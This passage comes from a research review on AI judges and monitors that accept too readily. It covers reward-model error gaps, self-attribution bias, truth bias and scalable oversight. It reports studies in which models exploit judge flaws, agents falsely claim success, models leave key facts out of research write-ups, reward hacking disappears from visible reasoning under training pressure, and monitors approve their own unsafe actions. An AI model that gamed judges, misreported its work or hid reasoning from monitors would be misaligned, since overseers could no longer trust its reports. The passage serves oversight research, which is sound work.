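| Judge and task | Valid work accepted | Invalid work accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, code feedback | 96% | 75% | 0.21 |
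| Llama 4 Maverick, proofs | 98% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 84% | 47% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, proofs | 91% | 38% | 0.53 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics answers | 61% | 2% | 0.59 |

The strict judge has the largest gap even though it rejects 39% of correct answers. But the wrong answers it graded were correct answers that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and these may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

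Models can sometimes learn despite a small gap. In an experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives an average gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Other models tolerated fewer wrong rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were wrong. The type of error also matters. In another experiment, on code, the model was trained with two sets of faulty rewards that had the same gap of 0.3. It scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

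The errors in these experiments were random, so the model could not learn to cause them, but real judges make errors that a model can learn to exploit. One judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning, whether or not any reasoning followed. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In a controlled test on arithmetic, researchers rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. When the word earned a reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and repeat what fools the judge.

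A judge's error rates can also worsen as training proceeds, because the model's mistakes become harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B caught 17% of the stronger model's errors. If the typical judge's rejection rate fell from 25% to that level, the gap would shrink from 0.21 to 0.13. Researchers have seldom measured this during training, but one study of medical answers suggests the same pattern. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. With a strong judge, this share did not rise. But even after training with the strong judge, judges who ignored the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the trained model had got better at meeting the criteria without giving better answers.

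## Are monitors lenient towards the AI agents they watch?

Language models tend to rate their own actions too favourably when they rate them in the same conversation. It is less clear whether monitors are lenient towards other agents, because few experiments have measured whether monitors believe another agent's explanations. Believing them would be risky, since agents' reports often make their work sound more successful than it was.

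### What a monitor can check

A monitor may receive several kinds of material about an agent, and some of it is only the agent's word.

| Material | Example | What the monitor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their results | A test command and its output | Read them in the log |
| Final report | "All tests pass" | Compare it with the log |
| Written reasoning | "This test looks outdated, so I'll skip it" | Compare its factual claims with the log, but not its account of why the agent acted |

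The log is a record that the software running the agent writes automatically, while the report and the reasoning are the agent's own testimony. Reasoning can reveal a purpose that the actions don't show, but a model can leave out what drove its decision. Some monitors see only a summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking a monitor needs to judge how confident the agent was.

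Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much worse a monitor detects faults when it can't see the agent's steps. Mohammadi scripted a customer-support agent that handled refunds correctly, then introduced one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A small Qwen model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

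Even with the full log, the model rarely caught false statements in the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to each of 50 otherwise correct runs. One was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared anywhere in the log. The model caught one of the four sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. These rates come from one small model and four sentences, so they may not apply to other monitors.

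### How models rate their own actions

Developers often ask a coding agent to review its own work, which makes the agent its own monitor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

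The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline format, the action appeared inside the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model acted and rated the action in a single response.

In the main coding experiment, models wrote patches for reported bugs in real software projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means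 perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given a working patch and a failing one, GPT-5 would put them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation, 8 times in the previous-turn format and 11 times in the same-turn format.

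AUROC does not depend on the approval threshold, so its fall means that GPT-5 became worse at telling working patches from failing ones. It raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. If the ratings follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, d′ equals √2 × z(AUROC), which means d′ fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, plausible explanations made judges more lenient without clearly changing d′. A developer can offset that kind of leniency by requiring a higher rating for approval, but this would not restore GPT-5's ability to tell the patches apart.

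The baseline of 0.99 is far better than most judges' results on the coding and mathematics tasks in the previous section. This suggests that the faults in the failing patches were fairly easy to spot, so the effect could be larger or smaller with subtler faults.

Khullar and colleagues also tested patches with security flaws. They planted unsafe instructions in the code that models were working on, kept only the patches in which a model had followed them, and asked monitors whether each patch should go ahead. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. Because every patch was unsafe, the test can't show whether self-attribution also raised approval of safe patches.

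The largest changes in risk ratings came from a simulation in which models handled company email and could leak confidential documents. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Large changes in the other direction, where the model rated its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common.

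Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its rating. In a new conversation, a model's average rating usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. The bias appeared when the conversation itself implied that the model had written the patch.

Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias either, though it did in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning may weaken the bias by making the exchange less like the one in which the model originally acted.

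The bias did not appear in every model on every task. In one test, researchers showed ten models fixed essays and rated how favourably each model treated an essay framed as its own. This framing made Claude 3.5 Haiku more favourable by 0.74 points, but it made seven of the models harsher, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. On average, the models became about half a point harsher.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests used short, simple exchanges. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions in which an agent takes many actions before reviewing them. They also studied models that monitor themselves, and reviewing the action in a fresh context avoids most of the problem.

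### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a stored set of actions that people or other models produced, which lets them compare many monitors on the same actions. Testing this way can hide self-attribution bias, which was strongest when a model rated something it had actually generated.

Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in formats that implied Claude had written them. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in these formats, the AUROC was 0.92 and 0.89. A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that the formats did no harm, and might then use them for self-review.

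The developer could also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose failing patches in the stored set rarely score above 6, so the developer approves anything that scores 7 or more. If the model later gives its own failing patches one or two extra points, many of them will be approved, even though the threshold worked well in testing.

The previous-turn format raised models' ratings mostly for their own patches. This suggests that the format does not simply make models more generous, since general generosity should have raised their ratings of all patches by about the same amount.

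Computer-use tasks were an exception, as models gave lower risk ratings even to actions that the researchers had supplied, so the format alone seems to have some effect. In an example from an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, researchers forced models to click a phishing link. The models then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

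### The dispute over self-preference

Other researchers have tested model judges for self-preference, a tendency to prefer their own answer when comparing two answers to the same question. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers often look only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this is still not a fair test. On questions a judge finds hard, its own answer is usually wrong, and it may also fail to recognise other models' mistakes. It may therefore mark its own wrong answers as correct without favouring them over other models' wrong answers.

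To separate the two explanations, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and checked whether the judge chose the substitute less often. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant, and the measured preference fell by 89.6% on average. The paper's conference summary instead describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances without the signature of true self-preference, so the 51% figure is safer to rely on.

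On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B initially seemed to favour its own wrong answers at a rate of 30.6%. After the correction, its preference was −5.1%, meaning it slightly favoured the substitutes. Qwen2.5-72B's preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Khullar and colleagues' result. They compared ratings of the same patch in different formats, so the difficulty of judging it can't by itself explain why a model rates the patch higher when it appears as the model's own earlier message. Difficulty could still affect the size of the bias, since a model that is unsure about a patch may be easier to sway.

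The two results are also fairly consistent. Khullar and colleagues found little sign that GPT-5 rated its own code more leniently than Claude Sonnet 4 did when the models rated patches in a new conversation. Roytburg and colleagues' correction removed much of the apparent favouritism in a similar setting, where a judge reads its own answer without having just written it.

### Does an agent's report deserve a presumption of honesty?

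Levine's two reasons for believing people by default are that most are honest and that checking everything would be too much work. Both apply less well to AI agents. A monitor can often check a claim such as "all tests pass" in seconds by reading the agent's log. Agents' reports are also frequently wrong, as Yang and colleagues found.

Agents also vary widely in how often they claim to have finished a task when the state of the system shows they haven't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and found rates from 13% to 89% depending on the model. The rates were higher on easier tasks because agents explored little before claiming to be done, so a monitor can't safely relax its checks on tasks that look simple.

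A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to try to invent a better method for training language models. The researchers compared the models' methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

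Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Fable's achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". But Fable mentioned the reruns only briefly in its final write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them in its write-up.

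Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups omitted important facts but were not directly untrue. A monitor that checked each sentence against the log might therefore have found nothing false. To catch the omissions, it would also have had to identify what an honest report should have included.

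This was one unusually difficult task, so it does not show how often agents' research reports mislead. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the models cheated deliberately, were confused or behaved incoherently. Any of these would make the report poor evidence, though a model that cheated deliberately would be more likely to hide the same fault again.

A monitor needn't distrust everything an agent writes. An agent's admission that it skipped a test is more credible than a claim that it ran one, for the same reason that people believe confessions more readily than denials. This is an inference from human behaviour, but it fits the Epoch case, where the most informative evidence was a remark that made the agent's own work look worse.

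### How far can a monitor trust written reasoning?

In the Epoch test, the models were more candid in their reasoning than in their write-ups, but training can make reasoning less candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

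Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. If the features are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have seen fewer signs of hacking as the behaviour got worse.

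Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. The model in that run mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the numbers may differ elsewhere. Even so, a monitor's developers need to know how the agent was trained before they treat an absence of suspicious reasoning as reassuring.

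### Do monitors believe other agents' explanations?

There is very little direct evidence on whether monitors are lenient towards the AI agents they watch. To test this directly, researchers would show a monitor the same harmful and harmless actions by another agent, with and without the agent's explanation, and measure how the explanation changed the rates of missed harmful actions and false alarms. In most of the relevant experiments, a judge instead decides whether an agent completed a task, and many of these experiments use older or smaller models.

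Those experiments suggest that judges sometimes give an agent's account too much weight. In an example from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a web agent failed several times to apply a filter and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated the claim in its own reasoning and marked the run as a success. This was also the typical mistake of judges in tests by Sun and colleagues. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning, while keeping its actions and screenshots fixed, could make judges accept more failed runs. The paper names truth bias as one possible explanation.

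Advani attributes many wrong verdicts to the confident language of agents' closing messages. But the same judges also did badly on a set of tasks where agents wrote no closing messages. Their best AUROC there was 0.54, barely better than guessing, and they tended to treat long, complex sequences of actions as signs of success. So hiding an agent's account from a judge won't necessarily help if the judge can't tell whether the actions worked.

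Mohammadi's study includes a small test with real agent errors. A Qwen model handled 60 support cases, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them. When the same model reviewed every step in a separate context, it missed seven of the 13. In all seven, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that read as though it had resolved the case.

A monitor may also accept a bad explanation because it cannot follow the technical argument. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. Although the jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It often chose "partially correct" instead.

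In one case, a model claimed that a program reserved too little memory for a piece of text because a special character would make the text seem shorter than it was. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, but it was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at that character. When the researchers told the jury to quote evidence from the code for each part of an alleged flaw, the jury became too strict and labelled almost no analysis correct.

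## Why would a language model accept too readily?

The prompt is the best-supported cause. Changing only the instructions or examples can move a judge's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points or more. Training probably matters too, because models from one company can accept very different shares of the same statements, but it is unclear which part of training is responsible. A judge with weak evidence has to guess, but that doesn't explain why it guesses "true" so often.

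### Learning from sincere text

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of human writing, a stage called pre-training. Most writers mean what they write, and few statements are labelled as lies. A model that predicts such text well may therefore learn to treat statements as honest. Barkett and colleagues report that Markowitz and Hancock favoured this explanation and expected truth bias to persist as models improved.

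If they are right, models that learned from similar text should have similar truth biases. The first three chatbots did, but o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released together, differed by more than 36 percentage points on the same hotel reviews and the same neutral question. Their pre-training text may have differed, but differences in later training seem a more likely source of such a large gap. A direct test would compare a model straight after pre-training with its finished version, but the truth-bias experiments described so far used finished models.

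A model could also learn suspicion from human writing. In crime fiction and court reports, people who deny an offence often turn out to be guilty. A model that learned this pattern might trust people who describe their friends and doubt people who deny cheating, as Gemini did in Markowitz and Levine's 2025 experiments. But if training text can explain a bias in either direction, researchers can predict little from this explanation unless they examine the text first.

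### Learning from human approval

After pre-training, developers usually train models further on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Sycophancy means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them, often at the expense of accuracy. Barkett and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that sycophancy arises when the systems that predict human preferences favour sycophantic answers over truthful ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines where in training sycophancy emerges and, as its title suggests, disputes that explanation.

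Truth bias differs from sycophancy, because believing a stranger is different from agreeing with a user. Barkett and colleagues see sycophancy in GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1, because these models recognised most honest reviews but few deceptive ones. But the user in their experiment had not written the reviews and gave no opinion of them, so a model could call a review fake without contradicting the user. The two tendencies can conflict when a user says that a report looks false, since sycophancy tends to make a judge reject the report and truth bias tends to make it accept the report.

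Models treat users' claims differently from other people's. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when they evaluated both answers side by side. Casual feedback from the user swayed them more than a formal critique, even when the casual feedback gave no reasons. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than with a third person's beliefs.

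Sycophancy should cause over-acceptance mainly when the user wrote the work or has endorsed it. It should make a model more likely to accept a flawed proof when a student asks "Is my proof right?" than when a developer has the model judge a batch of anonymous proofs. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a design that could measure this difference. A model first comments on a post as the work of an unnamed narrator, then replies to the same post as if the user had written it. If a judge accepted more work when it was presented as the user's, the increase would measure sycophancy. Any over-acceptance of the narrator's work would need another explanation.

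One possible reason is that models defer to apparent expertise. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models defer more to claims framed as coming from an expert than to users' opinions. A model might defer in the same way to an AI agent's confident technical report, although the agent is not the user.

### Guessing when the evidence is weak

A model with little evidence about whether a statement is true may rely on its expectations, as Street argues people do. If it expects most statements to be true, it would accept most of them. This would fit the results on the belief-based texts that Velutharambath and colleagues collected, where models performed near chance and mostly answered "truthful".

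This explanation fits the hotel reviews less well. The table shows discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from Barkett and colleagues' results, for four models that had been told half the reviews were fake. A negative c means the model leaned towards answering "honest".

| Model | Judged honest | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 1.27 | −1.25 |
| OpenAI o3 | 56.5% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
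| DeepSeek R1 | 74.5% | 0.41 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.5% | 0.13 | −0.06 |

V3 could barely tell honest reviews from fake ones and divided its verdicts almost evenly, as one might expect from a judge guessing from the stated base rate. GPT-4.1 told them apart much better but still judged 85% of the reviews honest. Its main problem on these reviews was its threshold, since with the same d′ and a neutral threshold, its accuracy would have been about 74% instead of 62%. The difference in d′ between GPT-4.1 and o3 could be due to chance, as there were only 100 reviews of each kind, but the results show no sign that GPT-4.1 accepted more reviews because it discriminated less well.

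### Instructions in the prompt

When a model has to guess, the prompt may determine how it guesses. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* with 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged every statement under instructions based on each of seven theories of deception.

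The choice of theory made little difference to average accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it greatly changed how many statements the models judged honest. They judged 88.1% honest with truth-default theory and 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give more checkable details.

A summary of the theory's principles produced most of this effect. In half the runs, the models also received passages retrieved from the theory's main publications. Those passages lowered the average truth bias only slightly, from 59.7% to 57.0%, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for deciding without good evidence, but no better way of recognising lies. Levine developed truth-default theory, but he did not help build the systems or analyse the results.

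One set of interviews about cheating was an exception to the averages, with accuracy ranging from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Unless those interviews were mostly truthful or mostly deceptive, a change of threshold alone could not produce such a range, so some theories probably also changed which speakers the models believed.

### Examples in the prompt

Developers often give a judge a few graded examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the verdicts in those examples affect the judge's own. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, checked another model's answers to questions about videos against reference answers. The researchers kept 200 answers fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. Two people also graded each answer, and another model settled their disagreements. This process accepted 56.5% of the answers.

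| Verdicts in the four examples | Judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

When most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge accepted 86% of the answers it judged, 29.5 points more than the human consensus. When most were rejected answers, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. On a second set of 200 answers, mostly accepted examples raised the rate by 19.5 points, and mostly rejected examples did not lower it.

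By these counts, the examples mainly moved the judge's threshold. The threshold, c, was about −1.1 with the mostly accepted examples and −0.1 to −0.2 with the other three sets. Sensitivity, d′, was about 0.8 with that set, within the range of 0.4 to 0.9 for the others.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers. Accepted examples would strengthen that tendency, while rejected ones would first have to overcome it. They did not record the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No", which would have tested this idea directly. Their results give it limited support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human consensus did in three of four cases.

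The asymmetry may not hold for other judges. The study used one small model and only one set of examples for each skew, and the acceptance-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. Nobody tested a stronger skew towards rejection. Other prompt changes can make a model stricter, as Barkett and colleagues' one-sentence warning did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect could still be common, because developers tend to pick good answers as examples.

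Smaller changes to the prompt also shift the model's threshold for accepting a claim, measured by c. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options shifted c by 0.78 on average, and including a sentence about the base rate shifted it by 0.42. The corresponding changes in d′ were only 0.16 and 0.13. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a judge that is lenient under one prompt may not be lenient under another.

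### Separate signals for true and false

Models may also represent truth and falsehood in a way that makes some claims hard to classify. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied 16 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some true, some false, and some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

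The probes detected internal patterns for "true" and "false" that were only partly opposed. The two would be exact opposites if the model placed every claim on a single scale from false to true. The probes also detected a third pattern for claims that the model had no basis for classifying as either true or false. Shifting a model's internal state along the "true" pattern changed the probability of correct endings more than that of random ones, which suggests that the pattern affects what the model writes.

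Separate signals for truth and falsehood could lead a judge to accept too many claims if it rejects a claim only when it finds signs of falsehood. That judge would accept the claim about Staakess, but one that accepts a claim only when it finds signs of truth would reject it, so separate signals don't by themselves favour acceptance. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models directly, the answers tended to favour one label, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often.

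The models tested had only about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the statements were simple facts with no speaker whose honesty was in question. Still, the results suggest a possible source of error in agent monitoring. A monitor that sees only the message "all tests pass" has as little basis for a verdict as it would for the claim about Staakess, and its response may depend on how it treats missing evidence.

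### Differences between models, lie bias and reasoning

When two models respond differently to the same question, the difference must come from the models rather than the prompt, and later training is a plausible source. The full title of *Represented but misread* states that such training changes how language models read out what they represent. Two models could therefore have similar information about a claim and still give different verdicts.

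Poor discrimination also doesn't fully explain why some models are more truth-biased than others. In Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate of the four models and the most truth-biased.

Sycophancy doesn't easily explain Gemini's lie bias, unless the model took the question about lying as a hint that the user expected a lie. Street's account fits better, because people questioned about cheating have more reason to lie than people describing their friends. However, an accurate expectation of how often people lie should also have made the model more trusting when most of the speakers were honest, and it did badly in that setting. The model may have relied on a stereotype of suspects that was not based on how often these speakers lied.

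Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts an automatic tendency to believe, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, accepted reviews as genuine more often than its non-reasoning model, V3. R1 was also somewhat better at telling genuine reviews from fake ones, so a weaker ability to recognise fakes does not explain its higher acceptance rate. Reasoning may separately affect how well a model distinguishes genuine reviews from fake ones and how readily it accepts a review as genuine.

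*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that reasoning had a similarly mixed effect on sycophancy. It usually made final answers less sycophantic, but in some cases a model gave an unbiased answer without reasoning and a sycophantic one with it. Extra reasoning steps give a model more chances to find an error, but also to justify the answer it already favoured.

### How to tell a shifted threshold from poor discrimination

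Asking a judge to rate its confidence in each claim, as well as give a verdict, could show whether it accepts too much because its cut-off is too low or because it can't tell true claims from false ones. Suppose two judges accept every claim they rate 5 or higher out of 10. One rates true claims about 9 and false claims about 7, while the other rates all claims about 8. Both accept everything. Raising the cut-off to 8 would make the first judge reject the false claims, but it wouldn't help the second tell them apart from the true ones.

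Researchers would need a balanced set of claims whose truth they had checked independently. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* explains that each confidence level acts as a threshold, so the judge's confidence ratings show how many true and false claims it would accept at each one. AUROC then measures how well the judge tells true claims from false ones, without assuming normal distributions. The ratings can also show whether true and false claims have equal spread.

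The researchers could then repeat the test, telling the judge each time that a different share of the claims is false, such as 10%, 50% or 90%. If the acceptance rate changed while AUROC stayed high and steady, the judge could tell true claims from false ones, and the prompt would be shifting its threshold for accepting them. An AUROC near 0.5 at every stated rate would mean that the judge could not tell them apart, whatever its acceptance rate.

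Varying the strength of the evidence would also test Street's explanation. A monitor might see only an agent's report in one condition, part of the log in another and the full log in a third. If the monitor relies on expectations only when evidence is weak, the stated base rate should affect its judgments less as it sees more of the log. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses a related method to study when models decide to act. It plots how often a model answers "yes" against a score for the strength of the evidence. The steepness of the curve measures discrimination, and the threshold is the point where answers shift from mostly "no" to mostly "yes".

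### Does truth-default theory explain models' behaviour?

Truth-default theory describes how some models behave, but there is little evidence that it explains why. GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception when nobody asked about it, much as the theory predicts for people. But a model may leave lying out of its answer because the task did not call for it. The theory also predicts that a direct question about lying prompts suspicion, yet the first chatbots judged 99% of messages honest when asked such a question.

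Levine's reasons why believing others is useful to people do not easily apply to language models either. A model would have to learn to believe others through training, perhaps by imitating human writing, and researchers have not shown that this happens.

Higley reports that Markowitz and Levine's 2025 findings suggest "humanness" may be a boundary condition for theories of deception detection, meaning that the theories may hold only when the judge is human. Markowitz and Levine's experiments partly support this, since Gemini showed a strong lie bias in situations where people do not. But they tested only one model, and other models do tend to judge statements to be true. Limiting the theories to human judges also would not explain why GPT-4.1 accepts statements so much more readily than o3.

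Street's account better explains why Gemini's bias changed direction between topics, because it predicts that judgments depend on context. But it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4.1 leaned heavily towards belief even though it distinguished true from false fairly well and had been given the base rate.

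## How does over-acceptance affect scalable oversight, and does debate reduce it?

When an AI system knows more than its judge, the judge often adopts the system's answer, whether it is right or wrong. This can look like good oversight, because a capable system is usually right. In several experiments, people judged more accurately when a second AI argued against the first. Language models acting as judges have benefited less reliably, and mainly when the second AI was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the second AI's objections.

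### Deference that looks like oversight

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that participants had exposed the model's weak points by cross-examining it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the gain, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. The averages were 3.6 and 5.8 when the experiment was repeated. If cross-examination had produced most of the right answers, longer conversations should have led to right answers more often. But people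 may also ask more about harder questions, so this is only indirect evidence of deference. On a reading-comprehension test, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 50, and suppose the model is equally accurate on both sets.

| | Model is 60% accurate | Model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
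| Errors the model makes | 40 | 10 |
| Errors the person corrects | 20 | 5 |
| Errors the person accepts | 20 | 5 |
| Combined accuracy | 80% | 95% |

The person and the model together score higher than the model alone in both cases, and their combined score rises as the model improves. But the person only catches errors on questions they already know the answer to. If a later model answers all of those questions correctly, its errors will all be in the half the person doesn't know, and the person will correct none of them.

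### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, to reduce the effect of prior knowledge. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right for three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to the chatbot, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its direct answers.

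Some participants did catch errors. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that made consistent errors or lied competently.

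In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

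Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, someone checking a legal answer might confirm that the rule it cites exists and become more confident that the rule applies to the case, even though a rule can exist without applying.

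Misleading evidence could also explain part of the result. GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where easily found material points to the wrong answer, and someone researching them with no prior belief would be misled too. Still, participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so their research helped somewhat.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, while two scored below 60%. These results are consistent with GPT-4's answers pulling both strong and weak researchers' scores towards GPT-4's own accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish this.

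### What a one-sided argument does to a judge

In that experiment, GPT-4 chose which answer to defend, an arrangement called open consultancy. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign the AI the wrong answer about half the time. A judge who always defers to the AI therefore scores about 50%, which makes over-acceptance easier to see.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested consultancy on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, discussed each claim with a GPT-4o consultant, and then judged it again. Their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

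Although this change is small, there was a large shift towards the consultant's side. The table combines the counts that Rahman and colleagues report for different groups of sessions.

| | Agreed with the consultant before | Agreed with the consultant after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
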